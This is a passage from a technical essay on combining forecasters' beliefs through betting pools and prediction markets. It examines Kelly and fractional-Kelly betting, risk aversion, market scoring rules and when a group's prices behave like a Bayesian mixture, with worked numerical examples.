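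The real sports data can't show whether the method picks the better model, because nobody knows the true probabilities. In four American football games, ESPN's model had the better average log loss and Brier score, but the Open Source Football model ended with the higher average credibility, 54.3%. Much of the difference in one of those games came from a late Seattle touchdown. Just before the touchdown, Open Source Football gave Seattle a 29.4% chance of winning and ESPN gave it 18.8%. The touchdown raised the consensus probability of a Seattle win from 24% to 85% and Open Source Football's share from 54% to 63%.

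For the 2022 baseball season, weekly forecasts of six division winners left FiveThirtyEight and FanGraphs almost level, at 50.9% and 49.1% on average.

The longest test covered 84 basketball playoff games in 2023, with more than 31,000 plays and wealth carried over throughout. FiveThirtyEight's model finished with 63.8% of the wealth against Beuoy's own model. It had been behind with 47% until a basket at the buzzer of one game raised its share to 69%.

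## Checking the members' attitude to risk

Some members of a group may not share a Kelly bettor's attitude to risk. A human trader may be more cautious, and a program trained to maximize average return will be less cautious. Even if such a member has accurate beliefs and reports them honestly, its stakes won't match those beliefs, so the group will no longer behave as a Bayesian over its members' beliefs.

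### Stakes that depend on the price

Economists describe attitudes to risk with a utility function u(c), the value a person places on having wealth c. The family they use most often is constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = (c^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

with log c, the Kelly bettor's utility, replacing the formula at γ = 1. An extra unit of wealth is worth c^(−γ). When wealth doubles, the value of an extra unit falls to a half at γ = 1 and to a quarter at γ = 2, so a higher γ means more caution. Members with γ = 0 care only about expected wealth. "Relative" refers to the fact that a member with a given γ bets the same fraction of its wealth whether it is rich or poor.

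Storkey, Millin and Geras (2012), in *Isoelastic Agents and Wealth Updates in Machine Learning Markets*, give the stakes for this family. A member that puts a fraction a(s) of its wealth on outcome s at price m(s) ends with a(s)/m(s) times its wealth if s occurs. At the best split, an extra unit of money must be worth the same on every outcome, so p(s)/m(s) × (a(s)/m(s))^(−γ) is the same for all s. Solving for the stakes gives

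a(s) ∝ m(s) × (p(s)/m(s))^(1/γ),

rescaled to sum to one. At γ = 1 the price cancels and the stakes equal the beliefs. At any other value the price remains in the formula. At even odds, Ada, who gives heads 60%, stakes 60% of her wealth on heads if γ = 1, 55.1% if γ = 2 and 69.2% if γ = 1/2. Her net bets are 20%, 10.1% and 38.5% of her wealth.

This dependence on the price gives a tester a way to measure γ. With two outcomes,

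log-odds of stake = (1 − 1/γ) × log-odds of price + (1/γ) × log-odds of belief.

The tester offers a member the same claim at two prices and compares the stakes, treating any cash the member keeps as a bundle of claims on both outcomes. A Kelly bettor splits its wealth the same way at both prices. Ada, with γ = 2, stakes 55.1% of her wealth on heads at a price of 0.5 but 47.3% at 0.35. The log-odds of her stake fall by 0.31 while those of the price fall by 0.62, so the ratio of the two changes is one half, which equals 1 − 1/γ.

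A stake at one price isn't enough to identify a member's attitude to risk, because a 55.1% stake at even odds could come from Ada with γ = 2 or from a Kelly bettor who gives heads a probability of 55.1%. Chakraborty and Das, in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, cite a general observation by Pennock that an outsider can't separate belief from utility using payments alone. The two-price test avoids this problem only by assuming that the member's utility belongs to this family and that its belief stays the same. The tester should therefore draw the prices at random and tell the member so, because the member may otherwise treat them as evidence about the coin and change its belief.

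### Prices and wealth when members share the same γ

In a pool, the price is still the wealth-weighted average of the stakes. Storkey and colleagues call a member's stake distribution its "effective belief". If all members have the same γ, they show that the price is

m(s) = [Σ vᵢ pᵢ(s)^(1/γ)]^γ.

This is a power average, which raises each belief to the power 1/γ, takes a weighted sum, and raises the result to the power γ. The weight vᵢ is member i's wealth share divided by the factor that makes its stakes sum to one. That factor depends on the prices, so the operator has to solve for weights and prices together. In the paper's experiments, an iterative method did this in 5 to 15 steps. The method also works when each member has its own γ, although the power average no longer holds.

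Once the outcome is known, wealth follows Bayes' rule over the effective beliefs, whatever the stakes. But a member's effective belief depends on the price, and therefore on who else is in the pool and how rich they are. In the table, Ada and Ben start with equal wealth.

| γ | Ada's effective belief in heads | Ben's effective belief in heads | Opening price | Ada's share after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
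| 1/2 | 0.774 | 0.018 | 0.396 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.350 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.187 | 0.322 | 0.710 |

After one head, Ada should lead Ben by 6 to 1. She leads by only 2.4 to 1 when both are cautious, and by 42 to 1 when both are bold.

Storkey and colleagues point out that replacing a member with two identical members, each with half its wealth, doesn't change the price. Merging members who disagree can change the price. At even odds with γ = 2, Ada and Ben together stake 80.05 of their 200 on heads, while one agent with 200 and a belief of 35% would stake 84.65. To match the pair, the agent would need a belief of 30.8% at even odds but 32.0% at a price of 0.35, so no fixed belief passes the merging test.

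### A price that matches nobody's belief

Suppose an event has three possible outcomes. One member gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. They have equal wealth and γ = 2. Because their beliefs mirror each other, their weights in the power average are equal, and the prices follow in three steps:

1. Average the square roots of the beliefs. This gives 0.605 for each of the first two outcomes and 0.316 for the third.
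2. Square the averages, which gives 0.366, 0.366 and 0.1.
3. Divide by their sum, 0.833. The prices are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

Both members give the third outcome a probability of 10%, but its price is 12%. Any weighted average of their probabilities is 10%, so the market fails the mixture test whatever weights an observer assigns to the members.

The first member stakes 65% of its wealth on the first outcome, 23% on the second and 12% on the third. Squaring an average of square roots gives the ordinary average when the members' beliefs agree and less when they differ, so rescaling raises the price of the third outcome, on which they agree. When γ is below 1, the error has the opposite sign, and at γ = 1/2 the third outcome's price is 8.1%.

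This symptom can appear only when there are at least three outcomes. With two, the power average always gives a price between the lowest and highest beliefs, so Ada and Ben's opening price of 0.322 looks unremarkable unless an auditor compares it with the wealth-weighted average of 0.35.

### Traders who also consume and save

In Storkey and colleagues' market, members bet all their wealth in every round and care only about their wealth at the end of that round. *Price Probabilities* (Massari, 2020) studies an economy in which traders plan over an unlimited future. In every period they consume part of their wealth and save the rest, and from the start they can trade claims on any sequence of outcomes. They all discount the future at the same rate, and the total available for consumption is the same in every period.

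If all the traders have the same γ, each trader's share of consumption after a sequence of outcomes is

share ∝ starting share × (probability the trader gave the sequence)^(1/γ).

At γ = 1 this is Bayes' rule. At γ = 2 each past observation counts as half an observation, and at γ = 1/2 it counts as two. After four heads in a row, a Bayesian would put Ada ahead of Ben by 1,296 to 1. The lead is 36 to 1 at γ = 2 and about 1.7 million to 1 at γ = 1/2.

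Massari forecasts the next period by taking the power average [Σ shareᵢ × pᵢ(s)^(1/γ)]^γ for each outcome and rescaling the results to sum to one. This formula resembles the one for the betting pool, but its weights are the consumption shares themselves, with no further adjustment for prices. The two models give the same opening price for Ada and Ben at γ = 2, but differ after that.

| γ = 2 | Betting pool | Traders who consume and save | Bayesian mixture |
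|---|---|---|---|
| Opening price of heads | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.350 |
| Ada's lead after one head | 2.45 to 1 | 2.45 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Price after one head | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.529 |
| Ada's lead after two heads | 5.62 to 1 | 6 to 1 | 36 to 1 |

The first two rows agree only because Ada and Ben start with equal shares and γ is exactly 2. At γ = 1/2, Ada's lead after one head is 36 to 1 in Massari's economy and 42 to 1 in the pool. So a builder who wants every observation to count as exactly half can't do so by setting γ = 2 in a pool.

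The rule about counting observations applies to the traders' shares. The forecast also depends on the power average, so it can fall outside the range of the traders' beliefs. This happens in the three-outcome example, where Massari's formula also gives 12%. Massari proves that forecasts in these economies are guaranteed to stay within that range only if every trader has logarithmic utility.

### Probabilities that change with the horizon

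An analyst can turn prices in such an economy into probabilities in two ways. The first is to rescale the prices of the next period's outcomes and repeat this after each new outcome. The second is to rescale the initial prices of all sequences of a given length. Massari proves that the second method gives probabilities that are consistent across different lengths only if every trader has logarithmic utility.

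The problem is clearest in the limit as γ approaches zero. Suppose either a or b occurs in each period, and one trader assigns probability 1/3 to a while the other assigns 2/3. In the limit, a sequence's probability is proportional to the higher of the two traders' probabilities for it.

For two periods, these are 4/9 for aa and bb, and 2/9 for ab and ba. They sum to 4/3, so rescaling gives aa a probability of 1/3. For three periods, they are 8/27 for aaa and bbb, and 4/27 for each of the other six sequences. They sum to 40/27, so rescaling gives aaa a probability of 1/5 and aab a probability of 1/10. But aa occurs exactly when aaa or aab does, and their probabilities sum to 3/10, not 1/3.

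Suppose a trader buys and sells at these probabilities and doesn't discount the future. An opponent sells the trader a claim that pays 100 if the first two outcomes are aa, for 33.33. The opponent then buys a claim from the trader that pays 100 on aaa, for 20, and another that pays 100 on aab, for 10. The opponent is now 3.33 ahead. If aa doesn't occur, all three claims are worthless. If it does, the opponent owes 100 after the second period but is certain to collect 100 after the third, and can borrow against it.

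The loser here is someone who treats the rescaled prices as beliefs. The economy's actual prices offer no such profit, because they include interest, which rescaling removes. With γ = 2, and ignoring ordinary discounting, the price of a guaranteed unit in the next period is 0.922 at the start of Ada and Ben's economy, 0.936 after a head and 0.926 after a tail. Each trader expects to profit from the other's mistakes and, at this γ, wants to consume some of the expected gain early, which lowers the price of future goods. The effect shrinks as one trader comes to hold most of the wealth. Because interest depends on past outcomes, rescaling one-flip and two-flip claims separately gives different probabilities of heads on the first flip: 32.2% from one-flip claims and 32.5% from two-flip claims. Under logarithmic utility, the price of a guaranteed unit depends only on the discount rate, so the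 two probabilities agree.

Massari notes that the opponent needs to trade both at the start and later. Someone who knows the final period can also avoid the loss by taking the probabilities for that length and deriving all the earlier ones from them.

Rescaling one period at a time always passes the coherence test, like any other rule whose prices are positive and sum to one. But the resulting joint distribution need not be a mixture of the traders' distributions. For Ada and Ben at γ = 2, the implied probability is 18.1% for heads then tails and 18.3% for tails then heads. Both orders lead to the same consumption shares, but the rescaling factors along the way differ. The gap between the two probabilities is small, but it rules out any mixture of fixed beliefs about independent flips.

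### Exponential utility

Some members may bet the same amount of money whatever their wealth. Economists call this attitude constant absolute risk aversion and represent it with the utility function −exp(−c/τ), where τ is the member's risk tolerance, measured in money. At prices m(s), such a member wants

τ × log(p(s)/m(s)) + a constant

claims on each outcome. The members' total holdings must be the same for every outcome. Adding up the demands and solving for the price gives

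m(s) ∝ Π pᵢ(s)^(τᵢ/T),

where T is the sum of the risk tolerances. This is a logarithmic pool, and with equal tolerances it is the equally weighted pool that Storkey and colleagues report. Constant relative risk aversion approaches a logarithmic pool too as γ grows, with wealth shares as the weights, but the members then hardly bet at all. In the three-outcome example, the logarithmic pool raises the price of the third outcome to 15%.

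Wealth doesn't appear in the formula, so a member gains no influence by winning. If Ada and Ben each have a risk tolerance of 20, heads trades at 0.29 and Ada buys 26 claims on heads from Ben. A head moves 18.5 from Ben to Ada, and then they make the same trade again at the same price. This market passes the coherence test but fails the mixture test. After six heads in a row Ben has lost more than his original 100, because exponential utility lets wealth fall below zero. Anyone who builds a market with this rule has to add a limit on debt, and the price stops matching the logarithmic pool once a member reaches that limit.

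### When economists treat a group as one investor

The economic theory behind these results began with groups that share risks. In *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy*, Wilson (1967) found that in one tractable case a group acts like a single person whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members by explicit formulas. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) gave the general condition for a group to act like a single person. The group must share its risks efficiently, meaning that no other division would make one member better off without making another worse off, and for each outcome every member's payment must be a straight-line function of the group's total.

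Ada and Ben meet this condition because they are Kelly bettors. If heads occurs, Ada gets six sevenths of whatever the pair has, whether they bet with a house or with each other.

Wilson stated that groups whose members disagree act as one investor if and only if they share linearly. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, proved that the "only if" part is wrong. Linear sharing is sufficient, but it is necessary only if every subgroup must also act as one investor, or if the group must do so whatever its members believe.

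A counterexample in an earlier version by Amershi and Stoeckenius also applies to the coin. Carol, who gives heads 35% and has γ = 1/2, joins Ada and Ben, who are Kelly bettors with equal weight. The three can act as one investor with a belief of 35% when deciding about the first flip, because Ada and Ben settle their disagreement between themselves and their joint belief then matches Carol's. Carol's share of the total changes with the size of the total, so the sharing isn't linear. Ben and Carol couldn't form such a group without Ada. After one head, Ada and Ben's joint belief is 52.9%, and the three no longer act as one unless Carol's belief also moves to 52.9%.

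A group can therefore act as one investor in Wilson's sense and still fail the mixture test or the merging test. Members who share γ = 2 also divide every total in fixed proportions, so under a fixed sharing agreement they act as one investor. They fail the mixture test because that investor's belief is a power average of the members' beliefs, which gives the third outcome 12% in the example above. Members with separate accounts have no fixed agreement, and the agreement implied by their bets changes with the prices unless γ = 1, so they can fail the merging test.

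For Kelly bettors in a complete market, the single investor holds the consensus belief of Rubinstein's 1974 theorem, which is a weighted average of the members' beliefs. Norman distinguishes this from Rubinstein's "composite belief", the special case with equal weights. Ada and Ben's opening price of 0.35 is both a consensus belief and a composite belief, because they start with equal weights. After one head, Ada has more weight than Ben, so their price of 0.529 is only a consensus belief.

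Papers on "representative agents" sometimes claim much less. *Belief aggregation for representative agent models* (Zimper, 2022) shows that if utility functions are well-behaved, then for any equilibrium in a complete market there is a belief with which a single investor would accept the same prices without trading. The formula for this belief generally uses the members' equilibrium holdings, so an analyst must solve for the equilibrium first. The existence of such a belief is little evidence that the group updates like a Bayesian. Zimper adds that in an incomplete market, several beliefs may fit the same prices.

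Norman describes how other economists preserve a single investor by adjusting the economy's total resources or its discount rate to correct an "aggregation bias". Norman's own solution gives the investor a set of probability distributions and has it judge each choice by the least favourable one. This solution can reproduce the original prices and trades, but the investor is not the single Bayesian of the mixture test because it needs a set of distributions.

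### Trading with a market maker

In many prediction markets, members trade with an automated market maker rather than with each other. The market maker always quotes a price, and each trader in turn buys or sells until the price reaches the level they want. In the most widely used design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price of an event from m to m′ gains b × log(m′/m) if the event occurs and b × log((1 − m′)/(1 − m)) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The operator chooses b and, if the opening price is 0.5, can lose at most b × log 2, or about 69 if b is 100.

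A trader who cares only about expected wealth moves the price all the way to their own belief, which erases the opinions of earlier traders. A cautious trader stops part of the way there. Chakraborty and Das prove for a broad class of these market makers that the new price lies strictly between the old price and the trader's belief whenever the two differ, and that it rises when either rises. The price is therefore an opinion pool of the opening price and the beliefs of everyone who has traded so far, even if no trader learns anything from the others.

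With the logarithmic rule, the result is a logarithmic pool exactly when traders have exponential utility:

log-odds of new price = α × log-odds of belief + (1 − α) × log-odds of old price, where α = τ/(τ + b).

Suppose the price opens at 0.5, and b and both risk tolerances are 100, so α is one half. If Ada trades first, she moves the price to 0.55 and Ben then moves it to 0.27. If Ben trades first, he moves it to 0.25 and Ada then moves it to 0.41. Whoever trades last has half the weight in the final price, while the first trader and the opening price have a quarter each.

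Chakraborty and Das point out that the market maker can still be described as a Bayesian who takes the old price as the prior and each trader's belief as evidence about the event. The price can satisfy Bayes' rule in this sense and still fail the mixture test, because this Bayesian does not weigh the traders as hypotheses.

A single trade produces a linear pool only if the trader has an unusual utility function that depends on the market maker's b. A trader with this utility function and budget B moves the price a fraction 1 − exp(−B/b) of the way to their belief, which is 9.5% when B is one tenth of b. Chakraborty and Das found, analytically and in simulations, that Kelly bettors behave almost the same way when their budgets are small compared with b. A large b therefore brings each Kelly trade closer to linear pooling, but it also increases the operator's possible loss and the influence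 of the opening price.

Letting traders return reduces the effect of their order. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, prove that if every trader keeps coming back, the price converges to a level at which nobody wants to trade again. With exponential utility, the final price is a geometric average of beliefs and doesn't depend on the order. The market maker acts like one more member with exponential utility, so Ada, Ben and the opening price each have a weight of one third, and the price settles at 0.355. (Its closeness to the Kelly price of 0.35 is an accident of these numbers.)

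When traders have constant relative risk aversion, as Kelly bettors do, the final price has no simple formula and can depend on the order in which they trade. Yu and colleagues show that this dependence becomes negligible as the number of traders grows. An operator with only a few Kelly bettors can avoid it by collecting their stakes in a pool, where nobody trades first.

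## Handling members who defer to the market price

The group updates like a Bayesian over its members' beliefs only if each member stakes the full amount given by the Kelly formula, and many bettors stake less. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance that a presidential candidate will win, and a forecaster you trust puts the chance at 90%. The Kelly stake is then 75% of your wealth, and few people would bet that much. Some hold back because they dislike the risk, and others because they suspect that the market price reflects information they don't have.

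A common compromise is fractional Kelly betting, betting a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount. At λ = 1/2, Ada, who gives heads a 60% probability, makes a net bet of 10% of her wealth at even odds instead of 20%.

### Why a smaller bet amounts to a blended belief

A member with belief p who faces a price m below p makes a net bet of λ(p − m)/(1 − m) of its wealth. Define a blended belief

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m.

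Subtracting m from both sides gives p′ − m = λ(p − m), so the net bet equals (p′ − m)/(1 − m), which is the full Kelly bet of someone who believes p′. The same substitution works when the price is above p. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this identity to reinterpret fractional Kelly betting as a statement of confidence, in which a member gives weight λ to its own belief and 1 − λ to the price. In a pool, the member's stake distribution is λp(s) + (1 − λ)m(s).

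It also helps to picture the member's wealth in two accounts. An active account with a fraction λ of the wealth makes full Kelly bets on the member's own belief, and an idle account holds the rest in cash. Only active money affects the price, so the price is the average belief weighted by active money:

m = Σ λᵢwᵢpᵢ / Σ λᵢwᵢ.

A more confident member therefore has more influence on the price, just as a wealthier one does. If Ada bets the full Kelly amount and Ben only a fifth of it, the opening price is 0.517 instead of 0.35, although they have equal wealth. After a head, Ada has 1.38 times Ben's wealth, and after a tail, Ben has 1.42 times Ada's. Under Bayes' rule these ratios would be 6 and 2.25. A designer who lets members choose λ should expect the overconfident ones to move the price most.

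### The first price is right and the reweighting is wrong

If all members use the same λ, it cancels out of the price formula, and the price is the ordinary wealth-weighted average. SimonM suggested in a comment on the online post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* that the Bayesian result might therefore hold for any shared λ. The reply was that the market opens at the right price, but winners then gain too little and losers lose too little, so later prices are averaged with the wrong weights.

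Substituting the blended stake into the payout formula shows by how much:

new share = λ × (Bayesian posterior) + (1 − λ) × (old share),

where the posterior treats the old shares as the prior. The table applies this to Ada and Ben.

| | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Opening price of heads | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| Ada's share after heads | 0.857 | 0.679 |
| Price after heads | 0.529 | 0.439 |
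| Ada's share after heads, then tails | 0.727 | 0.581 |
| Ada's share after tails, then heads | 0.727 | 0.603 |
| Price after heads, then tails | 0.464 | 0.391 |
| Price after tails, then heads | 0.464 | 0.402 |

After one head, Ben still has 0.321 of the wealth, so Ada leads by only 2.1 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. The order of the flips now matters too. Ada ends up with more wealth after a tail and then a head than after a head and then a tail.

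This rules out any mixture of fixed beliefs, but an auditor has to look in the right place. The half-Kelly prices imply a probability of 0.196 for heads then tails, and also 0.196 for tails then heads. With a common λ, the probability of outcome s followed by outcome x is always

λ Σ wᵢpᵢ(s)pᵢ(x) + (1 − λ)m(s)m(x),

which doesn't change when s and x trade places. So the group satisfies one of the two conditions for exchangeability at every point. It violates the other, which says that forecasts may depend on past outcomes only through their counts. The fault first appears in the price of the third flip. The price also never leaves the range of the members' beliefs, so checking the range won't reveal the problem.

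The group also fails the merging test. Suppose Ada and Ben each bet half the Kelly amount with a house at even odds, and Marge does the same with her 200. On the first flip, the pair bets a net 30 on tails, and so does Marge. If the coin lands heads, the pair has 170 in total and Marge has 170. On the next flip, Ada and Ben bet a net 13 on tails, while Marge, who now gives heads a probability of 37/70, bets 4.86 on heads.

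Even so, a group like this still learns. The earlier proof of the bound on log loss needs only one extra step here: ln(λp/m + 1 − λ) is at least λ ln(p/m), because the logarithm is concave. The result is

L ≤ Lᵢ + (1/λ) ln(1/wᵢ),

where L is the total log loss of the prices, Lᵢ that of member i's own beliefs and λ that member's fraction. With 100 equal members at λ = 0.2, the prices can trail the best member by up to 23 nats, five times the limit for full Kelly betting. Deference also protects members from ruin: a half-Kelly member keeps half its share even after an outcome it considered impossible.

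### A hundred members who bet a fifth of the Kelly amount

In the simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues where the price tracked a discounted frequency, λ was 0.2. Over the 150 rounds, the event's observed frequency settled towards the true probability of 0.5, but the price kept fluctuating. With their discount of 0.96 a round, an outcome 17 rounds old has half the weight of the latest. They chose 0.96 by hand to fit the curve from that run, so it isn't a general constant.

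Let V be the wealth-weighted variance of the members' beliefs. Under the update rule, a success raises the price m by λV/m and a failure lowers it by λV/(1 − m). In a full-Kelly group, wealth soon concentrates among members whose beliefs are close to the observed frequency, so V shrinks and the price settles down. At λ = 0.2, wealth stays spread across a wider range of beliefs, and the price keeps fluctuating. For a price near 0.5 to move 4% of the way towards each new outcome, as a discount of 0.96 requires, the wealth-weighted standard deviation of beliefs must be about 0.22. It would have been about 0.29 at the start, when beliefs were uniformly distributed and members had equal wealth.

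The simulated wealth fits this picture. The event occurred 69 times in the 150 rounds, for which a Bayesian starting from a uniform prior would have a posterior with a standard deviation of 0.04. The members' wealth was much more dispersed. It didn't match the posterior of a Bayesian who had seen fewer rounds either, so the group isn't simply a slow learner. While the discount stays at 0.96, the price will go on varying around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07, no matter how many rounds have passed. (Whether the members all keep some wealth in the long run matters for deciding if exact updating is worth having, a question for later.)

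### Choosing λ

If λ measures confidence, it should depend on how much a member knows compared with the market. Beygelzimer and colleagues give a case in which the blend is exactly right. A member bases its belief on t independent trials and treats the price as based on t′ other trials. Pooling the trials gives λ = t/(t + t′), so a member who has seen 20 trials and thinks the price reflects 80 others should use λ = 0.2.

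SimonM's essay *Never Go Full Kelly* reaches a similar rule by treating the bettor's probability and the market's as noisy measurements, each weighted by its precision. Half Kelly then suits someone who knows as much as the market but has different information. One-third Kelly suits someone whose private information is half as important as the market's. Someone who knows everything the market knows, and something more, can bet full Kelly.

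Averaging gives a poor estimate when each side has separate evidence pointing the same way. In the essay's example, you think there is a 40% chance that Bob is the killer because of a bloody sock, and Alice thinks there is a 20% chance because of a conversation she overheard. Someone with both clues might go above 40%. If Bob began as one of 100 equally likely suspects and the clues are independent, the combined probability is 94%, while the equal-weight average is 30%. The main justification for averaging is that, as the essay notes, a bettor who sees only Alice's price can't easily tell what evidence it is based on.

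The essay also reports Baker and McHale's argument for betting less than full Kelly, which relies on errors in the bettor's estimates. Suppose heads has a 60% chance, the odds are even, and the bettor's estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. A full Kelly bettor then stakes nothing half the time and 40% of their wealth the other half, and their wealth shrinks by about 0.1% a round on average. With half Kelly, it grows by about 1% a round, because betting too much reduces growth more than betting too little. Baker and McHale's rule of thumb sets the fraction of the Kelly stake at 1 − 1/(1 + S²), where S is the bettor's edge divided by its standard deviation. Here both are 0.1, so the rule gives one half.

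In the comments, a critic objected that someone with logarithmic utility should bet the full Kelly amount on their best probability, however uncertain it is. That is right for a probability already corrected for noise, while the argument for betting less is right for the raw estimate of 70%. A bettor who knew how noisy such estimates were would correct the 70% before betting. Baker and McHale's fraction also changes with the edge, so it gives a different λ for each bet, and the formulas that assume a common λ don't apply.

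Caution about risk can look almost the same as deference. If Ada bets half Kelly, she stakes 55% of her wealth on heads at even odds and 47.5% at a price of 0.35. Both stakes are within 0.2 percentage points of what she would bet if she were risk-averse with γ = 2. The two-price test can still distinguish half-Kelly betting from risk aversion if one price is extreme, because a half-Kelly bettor averages her belief and the price directly, while the risk-averse bettor averages the log-odds of the two. At a price of 0.02, the half-Kelly Ada stakes 31% on heads and the risk-averse Ada stakes 15%.

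Members can also be cautious by shading their probabilities. The online post *Kelly Bet or Update?* places only 90% trust in a model, and so multiplies every probability of winning that the model gives by 0.9. At even odds, this lowers a 54% chance to 48.6%, which is too low to bet on, while half Kelly would still bet 4% of wealth. As the post observes, fractional betting changes the size of a bet but never whether to make one. Members who shade their probabilities, by contrast, stay out of the market when their beliefs are near the price, so those beliefs don't affect it.

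### The argument for not betting at all

Economists have an argument for λ = 0. If every trader is rational and knows that the others are, each should ask why someone is willing to take the other side of a bet. In a rational expectations equilibrium, the price already reflects what the traders know, so it is at least as informative as any one trader's belief. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, the crux of the "no-trade" theorems is that a member who prefers its own belief to such a price is making a mistake.

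If every member follows this advice, the group can't produce a forecast, because the price contains information only if someone bets on a private opinion. At λ = 0, every member stakes its wealth in proportion to whatever the price is, so any price balances the bets and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If λ is tiny but equal for everyone, the market opens at the average belief of 0.35 and then hardly moves, as in the frozen market described earlier.

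Many people who trade would do better to defer to the market price. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite a prediction contest called ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of all entries beat 99.7% of participants. But a designer who wants a Bayesian group should do the averaging in the pool, because members who average their beliefs with the price before betting give the pool less information.

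### Garrabrant's inside and outside views

Garrabrant defends half Kelly betting in the essay that introduced Marge. A person keeps two sets of probabilities. The inside view is what their own reasoning implies, and they update it by Bayes' rule as well as they can. The outside view, which they use to bet, is the average of the inside view and the market's probabilities. This is equivalent to splitting their wealth into two equal accounts, one that bets according to the inside view and one that doesn't bet.

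For a single bet, this is the same as Kelly betting on a different belief. The difference appears on the next bet. Suppose someone has $100, split evenly between an active and an idle account, gives heads a 60% chance and can bet at even odds. They bet 20% of the active $50, or $10, on heads and win, which leaves $60 active and $50 idle. A Bayesian who began with equal trust in the inside view and the market would now give the inside view 60/110 of the weight, or 54.5%, and bet 20% of $60, or $12. Someone who restores the even split before each bet would move $5 to the idle account and bet 20% of $55, or $11.

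Garrabrant calls this a wealth transfer that subsidises deference to the market. But the rule takes money from whichever view has just done better, so the transfer can also go to the inside view. If the first bet loses, the accounts hold $40 and $50, and resetting moves $5 to the inside view, so its next bet is $9 instead of $8.

In Ada and Ben's market, the same resets cause the entire departure from Bayes' rule. After heads, Ada's active account grows from 50 to 85.71 and Ben's falls to 14.29. To restore their even splits, Ada moves 17.86 out of her active account and Ben moves 17.86 into his. Active money still totals 100, so the reset in effect moves 17.86 units of influence over the price from the winner to the loser.

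Garrabrant accepts the transfer because a person may doubt both their inside view and their ability to update it correctly, and a run of wins doesn't remove that doubt. A reader of the essay objected that someone who keeps beating the market should start treating themselves as someone who does.

Which of them is right depends on the coin's true probability. The table shows what $100 becomes after 200 flips at even odds for a bettor whose inside view is always 60%. In the last column, the bettor spreads the starting money evenly over every λ from 0 to 1 and keeps each λ fixed.

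| Heads in 200 flips | Full Kelly | Even split, reset each round | Even split, left to evolve | Money spread over every λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (inside view right) | $5,610 | $2,025 | $2,855 | $2,452 |
| 110 (truth halfway) | $97 | $272 | $99 | $203 |
| 100 (market right) | $1.70 | $37 | $51 | $44 |

The objection holds in the first row, where the winner should trust itself more, and in the last row, where the reset keeps moving money to a losing view. The reset is best in the middle row because its blended belief of 55% is correct. The inside view and the market are both wrong there, so evidence about which is better can't lead to the correct forecast.

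Investors know the reset as a constant rebalanced portfolio. After every period, they sell some of what has risen to restore fixed proportions. Koolen and de Rooij make this connection in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), and add that learning the best proportions from results leads to Thomas Cover's "universal portfolios". The last column of the table shows a simple version of this learning. In an earlier paper, *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008), Koolen and de Rooij bound the extra log loss from not knowing the best fixed split in advance. With two forecasters, it is at most half the logarithm of the number of rounds, plus a constant.

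### Letting the split evolve

A member who wants to act on the objection can stop resetting. Beygelzimer and colleagues propose treating one's own belief and the market as two experts and raising or lowering λ according to how well each predicts. When outcome s occurs, the standard rule sets

new λ = λp(s) / (λp(s) + (1 − λ)m(s)).

In the example with $100, this moves λ from 0.5 to 0.545 after a win and to 0.444 after a loss. The member doesn't need to compute the new λ, because leaving the two accounts alone has the same effect. Starting with an even split guarantees that the member loses at most half its wealth, since the idle half is never bet. The member also ends with at least half of what full Kelly betting would have produced, because the active account bets full Kelly with half the money.

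This repair helps the group more than the individual member. If Ada and Ben both let their splits evolve, their active accounts form an ordinary full-Kelly market. The price after a head is 0.529, as Bayes' rule requires, and the price after one head and one tail is 0.464 in either order. Ada's total wealth share is also the same in either order, at 0.614, but it isn't a posterior because it includes her idle money. An auditor should therefore read the group's weights from the active accounts.

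The prices pass the mixture test if the starting weights are the active amounts λᵢwᵢ, rescaled to sum to one. Members can start with different levels of confidence, and overconfident members lose their extra influence as they lose money. The designer only has to forbid transfers between the two accounts.

### Redrawing who is right each round

The other repair keeps the fixed split and changes the hypotheses. So far, each hypothesis has been that one particular forecaster is right throughout. Koolen and de Rooij instead put the prior on sequences of forecasters, so a hypothesis might be "the inside view is right on the first flip, the market on the second and third, and the inside view on the fourth".

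Suppose a coin with probability λ of choosing the inside view decides each round independently. A sequence's prior is then a product of λ for every round given to the inside view and 1 − λ for every round given to the market. Multiply each sequence's prior by the probability it gives the outcomes, and sum over all sequences. The sum factors into one term per round:

Π [λp(s) + (1 − λ)m(s)].

The fixed split assigns this probability to the outcomes, so the bettor who resets every round is exactly Bayesian over these sequences. After a head in the example with $100, the probability that the inside view was right *for that flip* rises from 50% to 54.5%. But the next draw is independent of the last, so the probability returns to 50% for the next flip.

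A drawback of this repair is that the bettor learns nothing about which source is better. Koolen and de Rooij are also wary of reading such a prior as anyone's real opinion about which forecaster is right when, because the modeller chose it to produce the desired blend. A builder should ask whether that opinion would be plausible. It could be for a forecaster who is good on some unpredictable share of questions, but hardly for one who is consistently good or bad.

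When all members share the same λ, the enlarged hypothesis for Ada is "Ada is the reliable member, but her forecast applies to each flip only with probability λ, and otherwise the market price does". The wealth shares are the exact posterior probabilities of these hypotheses. *Derandomizing Stochastic Prediction Strategies* (Vovk, 1999) uses the same construction for overconfident experts, who sooner or later rule out something that happens, but it falls back on a fixed, safe forecast instead of the price.

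That substitution removes the order effect. If Ada and Ben each average their beliefs with a fixed 50%, they stake 55% and 30% on heads every time, and Ada's share after one head and one tail is 0.541 in either order. Order matters under half Kelly betting because every hypothesis includes the price, which has moved by the second flip.

### Fixed share

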